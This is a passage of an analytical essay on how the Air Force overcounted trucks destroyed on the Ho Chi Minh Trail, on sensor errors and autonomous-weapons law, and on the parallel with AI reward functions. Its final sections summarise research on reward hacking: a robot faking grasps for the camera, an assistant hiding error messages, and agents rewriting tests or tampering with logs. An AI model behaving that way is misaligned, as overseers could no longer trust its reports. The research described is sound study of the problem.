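In May 1970 the headquarters of Pacific Air Forces compared aircrews' claims with sensor data on truck traffic. The data suggested that at most 2,100 more trucks had entered Laos from North Vietnam than had gone back, yet crews had claimed 6,294 destroyed and 3,688 damaged. Seventh Air Force replied that many trucks used roads where it had no sensors.

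The reply was reasonable, but Clay points out that if the sensors could not count trucks entering Laos, they could not reliably count trucks leaving it for the south either. Seventh Air Force relied on the count of departing trucks to show that few supplies were getting through, so it could defend its kill claims only by undermining its other main evidence of success.

The mismatch was larger a year later, during Commando Hunt V. Sensors counted about 4,500 more trucks entering Laos than returning. Analysts added 1,500 for trucks the sensors had missed and for any reduction in the fleet already in Laos, which put total losses at about 6,000. Crews had claimed more than three times that number destroyed or damaged.

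Task Force Alpha estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any one time, so the crews' claims amounted to about six hits per truck. The fleet estimate also relied partly on sensors, but even if the real fleet was twice as large, the claims would still mean about three hits per truck. North Vietnam had imported fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, and it needed some of them elsewhere. General William Momyer, who had commanded Seventh Air Force earlier in the war, later said that claims were at times double the total truck inventory.

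One reply is that crews could have hit the same truck more than once, with mechanics repairing it in between. The Bien Hoa test makes this plausible, since a flat tyre is easy to fix. The claims averaged 103 trucks a day over the 203 days of the campaign. If 6,000 new trucks, or 30 a day, replaced permanent losses, mechanics would have had to return about 73 a day to service. That would have been a lot of work for a fleet of 3,375, though some of the damage was slight. If trucks were repaired and hit again in this way, the total was a count of hits, which measured the activity of gunships and mechanics rather than the decline of the fleet.

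Others thought the claims were closer to the truth. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the Air Force historian Eduard Mark, who found a rough correspondence between the number of trucks North Vietnam imported and the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. Mark concluded only that the claims were a reasonable starting point for discussion. Imports can rise for reasons other than replacing destroyed trucks. North Vietnam ordered many more trucks in 1971, but 80 percent of the Soviet ones arrived at least six weeks before it invaded the South in March 1972, so Hanoi may have been preparing for losses in the invasion.

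Many officials reduced the figures. Senate staff reported in April 1971 that most of them took off about 30 percent, while the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency took off 75 percent. A 75 percent discount leaves about 5,200 trucks for Commando Hunt V, which fits the limit of 6,000, but a 30 percent discount leaves about 14,600. A fixed discount works only while the error stays the same, and the gunship crews had just changed their scoring rule. Discounting had also failed before. By one account, a Defense Intelligence Agency model that used lower loss figures than the Air Force's showed North Vietnam running out of trucks 14 times in 1969.

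### Observers on the road

All these checks tested the kill claims. To test the sensors, someone had to look at the road when the sensors indicated traffic. Airmen did this in the January 1970 trial, when they checked 15 sensor sequences and saw 31 trucks. Aircraft attacked 13 of the trucks, and crews reported 11 destroyed.

This was good evidence that the sensors could lead a crew to real trucks. It is less useful for estimating how often the sensors were wrong, because the published results give the total number of trucks but not how many of the 15 sequences were caused by trucks. Even if all 15 were, so small a sample could not rule out a false-alarm rate of almost one in five at the 95 percent confidence level.

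The trial could not measure misses because the observers went only where the sensors had detected something. Measuring misses would have required watching roads at times chosen independently of the sensors, including roads that had no sensors. Aircraft would have had to fly low over anti-aircraft guns for many hours, usually with little to observe.

Task Force Alpha later decided against fitting the trial's receivers to the wider fleet because they were expensive and navigators were already busy. It also noted that later use of the receivers had produced unspectacular bomb damage. Task Force Alpha thus judged the receivers partly by how many trucks they helped destroy, even though they also let airmen compare sensor readings with what was on the road.

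The Air Force also lacked a comparison group. In March and April 1971, crews who received sensor reports of traffic claimed 1,885 trucks destroyed and 398 damaged, a fifth of all claims in those two months. Clay cautions that nobody knew how many trucks the same crews would have found without the reports. Seventh Air Force could have measured the sensors' contribution by withholding the reports from some crews at random and comparing the results.

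### How much reached the south?

The campaign was meant to reduce the supplies reaching enemy troops. Seventh Air Force estimated that 60,518 tons entered Laos during Commando Hunt V and only 7,070 tons, about 12 percent, left it for South Vietnam and Cambodia.

This check on the truck count was only partly independent. Analysts counted trucks passing the last sensors in Laos, subtracted those that crews claimed to have destroyed between there and the border, and added a little for river traffic. If 100 trucks passed the last sensors and crews claimed 40 but destroyed only 15, the analysts would have recorded 60 getting through when the true number was 85. Excessive claims would have made the campaign look more successful on both measures.

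The estimate also left out most of what the sensors could not detect. Sensor strings covered only 3.5 percent of the roads that trucks could use in Laos. Sensors placed on one road to measure traffic into Cambodia had detected 11 vehicles by February 1971, probably because the cargo was going down a nearby river. Near Chavane, in southern Laos, sensors indicated that about 5,000 more tons of cargo had arrived than left. Some of it may have been destroyed or used locally, but any that was stockpiled would have been available the next season.

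Lam Son 719 briefly put friendly troops on part of the trail. They found more roads than the Air Force had expected, including some that did not show up in aerial photographs and that pilots could not see from above 1,500 feet.

Estimates of the share of supplies that got through varied widely. Momyer thought that about a quarter reached the troops in South Vietnam during the 1970–71 dry season. Thomas Thayer, who analysed the war for the Pentagon, thought that more than two-thirds of what started down the trail reached the battlefield. George Keegan, Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, believed that air power had impeded perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the enemy's supply effort. These estimates cover different periods, but they differ too much for that alone to explain.

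The CIA had relied less on pilot reports. For the wet season of 1970, its analysts had reports from North Vietnamese supply stations that put traffic at 22 tons a day in June and 7 in July. With so little moving, the bombing could not have destroyed much. The analysts considered pilot reports almost inevitably prone to large errors. They also questioned the method for converting those reports into tons of lost supplies, and noted that its results conflicted with other intelligence.

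### Did the campaign work anyway?

The bombing may have worked even if the count was bad. Colonel Herman Gilster, an Air Force operations analyst, argued after the war that the amount of supplies getting through peaked in the 1969–70 dry season and fell sharply in the next two. He suggested that North Vietnam may have invaded in March 1972 because its stocks in the South would soon have been too low to support an offensive. Momyer considered the absence of a major attack in the spring of 1971 conclusive proof that the bombing had worked.

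Momyer took the lack of an offensive as evidence of success, and Gilster suggested that an offensive might also be a result of success. Either could be right about his own year, but if both outcomes can count as evidence of success, testing the claim requires other evidence, such as a reliable record of supplies. The best record available came from the sensors, whose coverage was in doubt.

In 1970, a study sponsored by the Office of the Secretary of Defense concluded that the bombing in Laos did not limit enemy activity. It found that enough supplies had reached South Vietnam to support more fighting than the enemy chose to start, and that 85 percent of enemy supplies came from sources the bombing did not affect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that an enemy with plenty of spare capacity would have had no reason to keep expanding the trail. The objection is fair, but the North Vietnamese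 also built roads to get around the bombing. In their assessment of Commando Hunt V, the Joint Chiefs concluded that the enemy could sustain a long war almost indefinitely but could not support major offensives in Cambodia and northern South Vietnam at the same time.

Clay takes a middle position, arguing that the campaign apparently did more to contain the enemy than any before it but could not reduce supplies below the enemy's minimum needs. Some reduction seems likely, given how many trucks the gunships hit, but its size is unknown, and the record number of claimed kills is little help in estimating it.

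### Effort went where the count could rise

How people measure success affects what they try to do. Task Force Alpha had already begun to favour programmes that could produce reportable bomb damage over those that counted traffic. Other useful work also looked less valuable because it left nothing to count.

In northern Laos, aircraft defended government outposts by circling overhead or bombing suspected troop positions. They usually caused no visible damage. Clay notes that these missions could matter more to the survival of friendly troops than attacks on trucks, and suggests judging them by whether the troops held their positions. In February 1971 the American ambassador, McMurtrie Godley, asked for gunships used against trucks to help defend Long Tieng, a northern base. He accepted that they would normally be better used against trucks but wanted to strike "the python's teeth". Cole writes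 that the AC-130's effectiveness against trucks had overshadowed its potential for other tasks.

The same problem arose on rivers, where the North Vietnamese floated supplies in drums and watertight bags. These made no engine noise, did not shake the ground and could not be counted as trucks. Colonel Charles Morrison of Seventh Air Force's staff found his colleagues "so truck oriented" that it was hard to make them see how easily the enemy could switch between roads and rivers.

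### Why the doubts changed so little

Pacific Air Forces questioned the truck claims as early as May 1970, and the CIA questioned them in October, but the gunship crews adopted their generous scoring rule after that. According to the footnotes in Clay, Seventh Air Force prepared a briefing on the claims' credibility in April 1971, the last month of the campaign, and an evaluation of the gunships' ammunition in July. The Bien Hoa test needed little more than a gunship, some trucks and people to inspect them, so the Air Force could probably have held it before the dry season began.

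The discovery took so long partly because every discrepancy had an innocent explanation. Coordinates could be wrong, trees could hide wrecks, and trucks could use unknown roads. All of these happened, but nobody knew how often, so a defender of the count could use them to explain a gap of any size.

The people who counted destroyed trucks also had reasons to believe their counts. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, insisted that his crews' claims were accurate because they claimed only trucks that exploded or burned. The AC-130 crews did not follow that rule until after Bien Hoa, so Fairbrother's wing may have been stricter. Another special operations commander suspected that airborne controllers were "telling commanders what they want to hear". Neither man had to think that anyone was lying. A gunship crew that saw its shell hit a truck at night had good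 reason to think the truck was destroyed, much as U-boat crews had believed in the sinkings they counted by ear.

Even Commando Bolt, the scheme for bombing trucks at points along a sensor string, produced opposite judgements. Crews reported destroying 338 trucks in 2,586 strikes on moving traffic during Commando Hunt V. Air Force analysts considered the crews' reports conservative, because cloud hid the results of nearly 40 percent of the strikes on trucks. General Slay thought nobody could prove the scheme had destroyed a single truck. Both views could be correct, because Slay was talking about proof.

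Many officers also thought the count was good enough for comparing one year with another. Clay reports no dispute that the truck-killing force was doing better than ever. But such a comparison is reliable only if the scoring stays the same. The number of trucks reported destroyed rose two and a half times from the 1969–70 dry season to the next, but only about 1.7 times under the stricter gunship rule. The force did improve, but the change of rule made the improvement look larger than it was.

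Accident boards have an easier task because they begin with a known error. After Patriot shot down the Tornado in 2003, investigators knew what the aircraft was, where it had come from and which battery had fired, so they could trace the error to the broad missile profile. Investigators had no such starting point for a truck that passed undetected through Laos, because no crew reported it and the men who received its cargo were on the other side.

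The misses became obvious when North Vietnam invaded the South in March 1972 with tanks, artillery and large stocks of supplies, many of which had come down the trail undetected. Clay, by then commander of Pacific Air Forces, asked how the Air Force had missed so much. C. V. Sturdevant, an analyst at his headquarters, replied on 20 May that the Air Force had wrongly assumed its sensors covered enough of the road network. The sensors had not failed, he said, but they monitored only some of the roads the Air Force knew about and none of the others.

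## What fixes were tried, and what did each achieve?

Sensors on more roads would have reduced the misses that Sturdevant described. They would not have helped with lightning or decoys, or shown whose truck was on the road. People who build and use sensor-based systems have tried adding a different kind of sensor, restricting where and when the system operates, and having a person check the result. More recently, they have let software learn the target profile from examples.

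### A second sensor

The best-documented attempt in Laos paired microphones with EDET III ignition detectors, which raised the share of audio checks that found a truck from 6 to 50 percent. According to *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses*, the pairing produced about eight times as many truck identifications per hour of a technician's time. Listening also took only a fifth as long, so a technician could cover a field four or five times as large. If both figures describe the same field, technicians identified about 1.6 times as many trucks in a fifth of the listening time.

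The gain was mostly in labour. The microphones were no better than before, but the ignition detectors told technicians when to listen.

A technician who waited for an ignition detector to respond would usually miss diesel trucks, but random checks could still find them. If ten of every hundred checks had been random, the technician would still have heard about 46 trucks instead of 50. Over a season, the random checks would also have given the Air Force some idea of how many trucks the detectors were missing.

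A second sensor removes a false alarm only if it doesn't respond to the same cause. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false alarm on 10 of every 100 occasions when no truck is present, and analysts count a detection only when both respond. The number of false alarms that remain depends on how many have a shared cause, such as a storm, that always triggers both sensors.

| False alarms with a shared cause, out of each sensor's 10 | Occasions when both sensors respond, per 100 |
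|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 10.0 |

If each sensor has a false-alarm rate *f*, of which *s* comes from shared causes, both sensors give a false alarm together at a rate of *s* + (*f* − *s*)² / (1 − *s*). When a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from shared causes, this joint rate is nearly double what it would be with no shared causes. When half do, the second sensor removes only about half the false alarms.

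In Laos, lightning could easily have caused false detections by both the ignition detector and the microphone, because it produces a radio pulse and thunder. A microphone that responded automatically to any loud noise would often have confirmed the ignition detector's mistake. The pairing worked because a technician listened to the sound and could usually tell thunder from an engine. Even so, the Air Force believed lightning occasionally interfered with identifying trucks.

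In June 1971, Task Force Alpha suggested putting the two devices into one case so that they couldn't land too far apart. This would also have allowed shorter strings and required fewer flights to drop them. The task force also wanted to add a vibration sensor. Ground vibration without ignition noise would then have suggested a diesel, with less doubt about whether the two sensors were near the same vehicle.

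The engineers did not expect to deliver the combined microphone and ignition detector before October 1972, and the Air Force had no firm plans for the version with a vibration sensor. The campaign was over by then, and Nalty writes that the South Vietnamese did not take over the sensor network. The evidence for this pairing therefore comes from a trial of separate devices.

In September 1971 Task Force Alpha also planned to test ignition detectors and a microphone along the Se Kong River in southern Laos to find motorboats. A microphone might have helped a technician tell a boat from a truck, but it would not have helped him tell a supply boat from a fisherman's boat.

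### Limits on place and time

The Air Force's assumption that traffic on the trail was hostile depended on the war continuing. General Clay warned that under a ceasefire the system could not distinguish friendly, enemy and neutral traffic.

If a ceasefire had brought two friendly or neutral trucks onto a road for every enemy one, an analyst who kept treating every truck as hostile would have been wrong about two trucks in three, even with the same kinds of trucks and the same sensors. Adding a microphone would not have helped, because friendly, neutral and enemy trucks sound alike.

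The assumption about who uses a road must therefore stay true for as long as the system operates. Many armies already limit where they use such weapons, and the ICRC wants a treaty to make limits compulsory. The treaty would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, limit the area, duration and number of strikes, and ban their use where civilians or civilian objects are present. The ICRC compares a weapon triggered by the signature of an enemy submarine with one meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the submarine's signature, but fleeing civilians may well be driving the same kind of truck.

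Restricting the type of target reduces the danger by changing the profile itself. Restricting area and duration, which Article 36 discussed in its 2019 paper, reduces it by limiting how many things the weapon encounters. If each encounter has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, cutting a hundred encounters to ten lowers the chance of at least one false alarm from 63 percent to about 10 percent. A short operation also leaves less time for a ceasefire to begin or refugees to arrive, either of which could change who is on the road.

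A cap on the number of strikes limits mistaken strikes even if nobody knows how often the profile is wrong. A weapon that can strike only once can hit at most one wrong object, though it may also harm people nearby. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions includes a limit of this kind. It exempts a weapon from its ban only if, among other conditions, the weapon carries fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to engage a single object.

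Limits on place and time have been tried longest on mines, with discouraging results. In 1907 states agreed that contact mines at sea should become harmless once their users lost control of them. A 1980 protocol restricted landmines, and a stricter version in 1996 required fencing and monitoring and limited how long some mines could remain active. Most states still thought this was not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997. The ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since then.

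A fence around a minefield protects people only while someone maintains it, and armies move on. A timer inside the mine works without anyone staying behind, but it only shortens the period in which the mine can go off by mistake. The magnetic mines off Hon La had timers, and a solar storm apparently set them off a month before the earliest was due to expire.

The ICRC's limits would also rule out some uses that armies value. They would probably have excluded an autonomous weapon that identified trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail by engine noise and attacked them, since civilians drive similar trucks. The limits are best suited to targets whose profile already distinguishes them fairly well from civilian objects, such as warships and military radars.

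### Where the UN talks stood at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva in November 2026 could have opened negotiations on a binding treaty. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported on the Friday that delegates had run out of time and were considering a non-binding deal.

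The conference ended the next day, 21 November, without a mandate to negotiate. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to JURIST, a group of government experts will draft it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding.

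The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of the convention's 128 parties as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward".

It does give the experts a text to produce and a deadline. But under the consensus rule, a majority could not force a treaty through in 2026, and the same rule will apply in 2028. Løvold expects that a decision on a binding protocol could still be delayed. For now, the limits the ICRC wants are proposals, though it argues that existing law already implies many of them.

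### What the law requires someone to verify

Existing law already contains a duty to check targets. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military one. Sari breaks this duty into four tasks:

- gathering information about the object
- assessing how reliable that information is
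- deciding whether the object is legally a military target
- confirming that the object about to be struck is the one the earlier work concerned

The duty to verify targets applies to each object. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether a sensor has found a launcher or a lorry. An object's location isn't enough either. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal rejected an attempt to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The protocol came too late to apply to the bombing of Laos, but by that standard, assuming that everything on a road was hostile would not have counted as verification.

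The law does not require an attacker to be certain that a target is lawful. Norway's military manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while the French and Spanish manuals require "reasonable certainty". A profile whose matches are lawful targets 60 percent of the time would seem to pass the Norwegian test but probably not the French one. Sari argues against any fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would cause.

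Denmark's manual asks for several types of information, preferably independent of each other. This is the same requirement that makes a second sensor useful.

Before a Harpy is launched, people make the legal decisions about which radars count as hostile and how close a match must be. The weapon then confirms that a particular radar matches, so it performs part of the verification. Sari and the ICRC disagree on this point.

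The ICRC accepts that machines can do technical tasks but insists that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and must do so before the weapon is activated. Sari's objection about estimating civilian harm applies here too, because at that point the weapon has not yet found an object to verify. He argues that if only people may verify targets, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw.

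Sari seems right about the timing. But an operator who knows that an area contains only enemy warships has already done much of the checking that matters, and the ICRC would confine these weapons to situations of this kind. Under Sari's reading, a person must still do the checking if that is feasible and would give greater confidence, other things being equal. The ICRC adds that an attacker may have to use a slower weapon if it would let someone step in and prevent civilian harm.

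The UN experts' draft text, as of June 2026, leaves the dispute open. It calls for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could mean a person must make every legal assessment, or only that a person must answer for the result.

### What a person can add

Requiring a person to approve each strike does not guarantee an effective check. Suppose half of a sensor's matches are real targets. A reviewer who sees only the word "match" cannot tell which ones are real. Whether she approves every match or rejects some at random, half of the strikes she approves will be wrong.

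Now suppose she also has a camera image that appears to show the target in 90 of 100 real cases and in 10 of 100 false ones. If she approves only the matches the image supports, 90 percent of the approved strikes will be right. The image raises the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, while a second look at the original reading would leave them unchanged.

She may also have information about the surroundings that the machine lacks, such as the route of a returning friendly aircraft or the start of a ceasefire. That can help as much as a new sensor. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little of either kind of information.

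In a January 1970 trial in Laos, navigators provided independent evidence by checking sensor readings against the road. *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses* reports that airborne controllers confirmed that the teams destroyed 23 trucks during the trial, and credited 11 of them to the aircraft with sensor receivers.

But the navigators had to record each activation by hand and work out whether the pattern looked like traffic, which limited how many sensors and how much road they could cover. Task Force Alpha estimated that equipping the wider fleet would cost 300,000 dollars, and it also worried that busy navigators might ignore the receivers.

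Software that recommends targets worsens this shortage of attention. If an analyst needs ten minutes to examine independent evidence about a target, she can check 48 in an eight-hour shift. If the software proposes 500 in that time, more than nine in ten will get no proper check, even if she formally approves every one.

Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* argues that using AI to recommend targets has so far tended toward more attacks with "scant human evaluation". It calls on states to stop this use until they have agreed on rules. These systems are not autonomous weapons in the ICRC's sense, because a person still decides to attack. But the distinction gives little practical protection if that person has no time to look at the evidence.

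### Learning the profile from examples

A learned system starts with many labelled examples, perhaps pictures of tanks and lorries, instead of a feature and a threshold that a designer has chosen. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the software's internal settings so that the software's answers agree more closely with the labels. People choose the examples and the labels, but the software's settings determine which features count.

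Sari uses the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, as a model. According to its manufacturer, the weapon learns the characteristics of a type of target before the strike and then compares them with the images from its camera. In normal use, the pilot assigns a particular target to each bomb. Sari considers a broader use, in which such a weapon searches an area for several types of vehicle and chooses among those it finds.

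A learned profile can use shape, texture and many other details at once. A heat sensor might not distinguish a tank from a lorry with a warm engine, but a picture usually contains enough information to tell them apart. Learning can therefore reduce both false alarms and misses, which moving a threshold cannot do.

Training is risky because it favours any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the target. Suppose an army photographs 100 tanks, 90 of them on the bare soil of a test range, and 100 lorries, 90 of them on grass. A program that learned only "bare soil means tank" would label 90 percent of the pictures correctly.

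| Conditions of use | Accuracy of the soil rule |
|---|---|
| Same mix of backgrounds as in the training pictures | 90% |
| Tanks and lorries both equally common on soil and grass | 50% |
| 90% of tanks on grass, 90% of lorries on soil | 10% |

Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. They have found real image classifiers that relied on the background, for instance recognising an animal partly from the scenery people usually photograph it in.

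Developers normally set aside some pictures for testing, but pictures from the same collection would not expose the soil rule. Ten thousand more from the same test range would not help, because they would all contain the same misleading connection, just as a thousand mines would all be exposed to the same solar weather.

The best-known story about this problem is of doubtful origin. In it, an army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network does well in testing but fails on new pictures because it had learned to recognise the weather, which differed between the photographs with tanks and those without. The details vary between tellings, and people usually don't name an experiment that anyone could check, so the story illustrates the problem well but is poor evidence that any such failure happened to a military system.

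Two simple tests can catch a background shortcut. A developer can blank out the vehicles and check whether a classifier can still predict the labels. If one can, the background reveals the labels, though the original classifier may not be using it. The developer can then paste the vehicles onto different backgrounds. If the original classifier's answers change, it is relying on the background.

Developers can remove a known shortcut fairly simply. If the model links vehicle type to the ground, they can photograph both kinds of vehicle on both kinds of ground. But they can only do this for features they have thought of. Even when the ground is matched, pictures of the two kinds of vehicle may still differ in the time of day, the camera or the angle of the shadows.

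This makes the failures of a learned profile harder to predict than those of the older kind. Anyone who understood petrol engines could have predicted that an ignition detector would miss diesels, but there is no way to tell from the label "tank detector" that a program depends on bare soil.

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It is most concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation, because their target profiles could change after testing. Sari raises the related problem that a weapon that adjusts its own criteria for what counts as a target may be making a new legal decision instead of applying a person's.

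Developers can avoid that problem by stopping the learning before anyone uses the weapon. The ICRC says that the state must repeat its legal review if they later retrain the software in a way that affects how it selects or attacks targets.

A person checking a learned system can help if she sees the picture itself and not only the software's label. She would probably look at the vehicle and ignore the soil, so she and the software would tend to make different mistakes. This advantage disappears if the picture is too blurred for her to recognise anything, or if she has learned to trust the label.

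## In what sense is a reward function like a target signature?

A target profile and a reward function both score what a system records, which only partly shows what their writers care about. Strictly speaking, the reward function corresponds to the profile, and the signature corresponds to the recorded data that the reward function scores.

Reward functions and target signatures share a structure. The world is in some state *s*. A sensor, camera or log turns that state into a record *o* = *h*(*s*), where *h* is the whole process that produces the record from the state. The designer writes a rule *r*(*o*) that scores each record, but cares about *U*(*s*), the value of the state itself. For an ignition detector in Laos, *s* includes the truck, its owner and its cargo, while *o* is only a series of radio pulses. *U*(*s*) is high if the truck carries enemy supplies and low if a farmer is driving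 it.

If two states produce the same record, so that *h*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) = *h*(*s*<sub>2</sub>), then *r* gives them the same score. This holds for every *r*, including a neural network trained on millions of records, because *o* is its only input. An enemy truck and a farmer's truck with the same engine get the same score on ignition noise.

Sometimes the record does contain the difference, but the rule doesn't use it. A program that labels tanks by the soil under them also has a picture of the tank, so a better *r* would help. When a system fails, it therefore helps to find out first whether *h* lost the difference or *r* didn't use it.

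### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a case in which *h* did not preserve the distinction. Instead of writing a reward function, the researchers showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which clip was closer to the goal. Software inferred a reward function from the answers and used it to train a simulated robot. About 900 answers were enough to teach one robot a backflip.

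Another robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to block the camera's view of the object with its hand, without taking hold of anything. From the camera's angle, this looked like a real grasp, so people who preferred clips of a grasp also preferred these clips, and the training rewarded the robot for them.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This changed *h* but not the goal or the learning method, much as adding a second kind of sensor does.

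The problem also arises when software judges the images. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) acknowledges that its camera-based reward model for robots can give different states the same reward if they look identical because a relevant part of the scene is hidden. In the paper's tests, two cameras usually showed the whole scene. Another remedy is to give the model a memory or let it see the whole sequence of images, since two states that look alike now may have looked different earlier.

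*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts cases of reward hacking by what needs repair. Designers have to change what they reward if the scoring rule is flawed, and change the environment if the rule is reasonable but the environment has a bug or a missing constraint. The paper describes the boundary as fuzzy, and the white lines are an example because they altered the scene only to improve the judgements.

### The right score depends on what usually happens

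When two states look the same, the best score *r* can give them is their average value. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a fake one 0, and 95 of every 100 clips that look like a grasp show a real one. A score of 0.95 for each of these clips is then right on average.

But that average depends on the robot's behaviour as well as on the camera. If fakes are easier to learn and become half of the apparent grasps, the correct score drops to 0.5, while a reward function fixed earlier still gives 0.95. The ignition detector had the same weakness, because a smaller share of its alarms were correct when traffic was light. Traffic on the trail changed with the seasons, however, while training on a score can itself change how often the score is wrong.

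*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for people who judge an AI system from partial observations. In its model, a person sees only the observation *o*, forms a belief about which states could have produced it, and prefers whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. Training then favours behaviour that looks good to that person.

The simplest example is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. A person who sees a log without errors can't tell whether the assistant did nothing or hid a failed installation. If the person interprets clean logs optimistically, training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

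Lang and colleagues prove that when such training leads to worse results than the best available behaviour, at least one of two things has happened. In "deceptive inflation", the system causes people to overestimate its performance more than they otherwise would. In "overjustification", it sacrifices some performance to correct an underestimate, for instance by cluttering the output with detailed logs to show that it did the work.

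The gap would disappear if the person knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, because they could then score the system correctly on average without watching it. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it shows that the gap comes from a poor view combined with wrong beliefs about what the person can't see.

### What the training record cannot reveal

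Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that errors in the reward can't, in general, be found by searching the record that training leaves behind. They study language models that receive a reward of 1 when an automatic check accepts an answer and 0 when it does not. The check might run a program against a set of tests, and a faulty program can pass if the tests are incomplete. Moya and colleagues call these cases accepted errors, which are equivalent to a sensor's false alarms.

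Correct answers and accepted errors receive the same reward. Suppose the check accepts half of a model's answers early in training, and a tenth of the accepted answers are wrong, so the model is correct 45 percent of the time. If the check later accepts 80 percent but half of those are wrong, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the model's accuracy falls to 40 percent.

The record can't reveal this because it would be identical in two worlds with the same automatic check, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The model receives the same questions, gives the same answers and earns the same rewards in both, so every training step is the same too. A monitor that reads only this record will therefore raise the alarm equally often in both worlds, however much of the same data is collected.

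This is a worst-case result, because it allows any accepted answer to be wrong. Someone who understands the subject can read the program and judge it, but that judgement adds information the check did not supply. Moya and colleagues call this judgement an audit. They prove that a correction based on audits can reduce accepted errors while increasing correct answers, provided it is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the flawed reward. Airmen did much the same when they went to look at a road in Laos after the sensors indicated traffic.

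The analysis assumes that the check never rejects a correct answer, so it leaves out misses, which were perhaps the more serious failure on the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

### Four Goodhart effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a more general account of how optimisation breaks the link between a goal and its proxy. It distinguishes four effects, which can occur together. In its model, keeping whatever exceeds a set threshold counts as optimisation, so some of the effects can occur in an ordinary sensor.

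In **regressional Goodhart**, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing high scores also favors errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Similarly, a radar echo's measured strength is its true strength plus noise, so the echoes that cross the detection threshold are on average weaker than they appear.

In the **extremal** case, very high scores come from conditions unlike those in which people observed the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. The magnetic mines off Hon La fit fairly well, because the solar storm took them outside the conditions in which a fast magnetic change meant a ship. The fit is imperfect because the high reading came from the storm, not from anyone searching for one.

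In the **causal** case, someone acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, a teacher can change students' grades without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. None of the sensors fits this case exactly. The closest wartime example is the gunship crews' generous scoring rule, which raised the count without wrecking more trucks.

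In the **adversarial** case, another agent with different goals exploits the measure. For example, a ship's crew may tow a noisemaker so that a torpedo follows the wrong sound.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a second kind of adversarial effect, the cobra effect, in which the person using a measure creates the problem by rewarding others according to it. The name comes from a story that colonial officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Training on a reward function resembles the bounty more than the noisemaker. A ship's crew wants to escape whether or not the torpedo homes on sound, whereas a robot learns to fake a grasp only when its designers reward the appearance of one.

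In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described adversarial effects as unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy. Four years later, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) listed rewriting tests and tampering with logs among the known tactics of AI agents.

Diesel trucks don't fit any of the four effects well. Each effect describes a false alarm, in which something of low value gets a high score, but a diesel tank that drove past an ignition detector had a high value and got a low score.

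### Searching for the highest score

The first two effects behave differently, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each option has a true value *U* drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its proxy score is *U* plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. A search picks the option with the highest proxy score from a number of options.

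The sum of two such quantities has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 options scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 on the proxy. *U* and the error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any score is error, and this option's true value averages only 2.3.

This is the regressional effect, and its main consequence is that the chosen option tends to be worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* calls this effect the easiest to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects the estimate. Here the correction is to halve every score, which keeps them in the same order. The highest-scoring option is therefore still the best choice available, and looking at more options still helps.

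Now suppose one option in 1,000 is a decoy with a proxy score of 6 and a true value of 0. By the formula for repeated encounters, the chance that a search over 10 options includes a decoy is 1 − 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 percent. A search over 10,000 almost certainly includes one. The larger search then selects a decoy unless a genuine option scores above 6, which happens about one time in ten.

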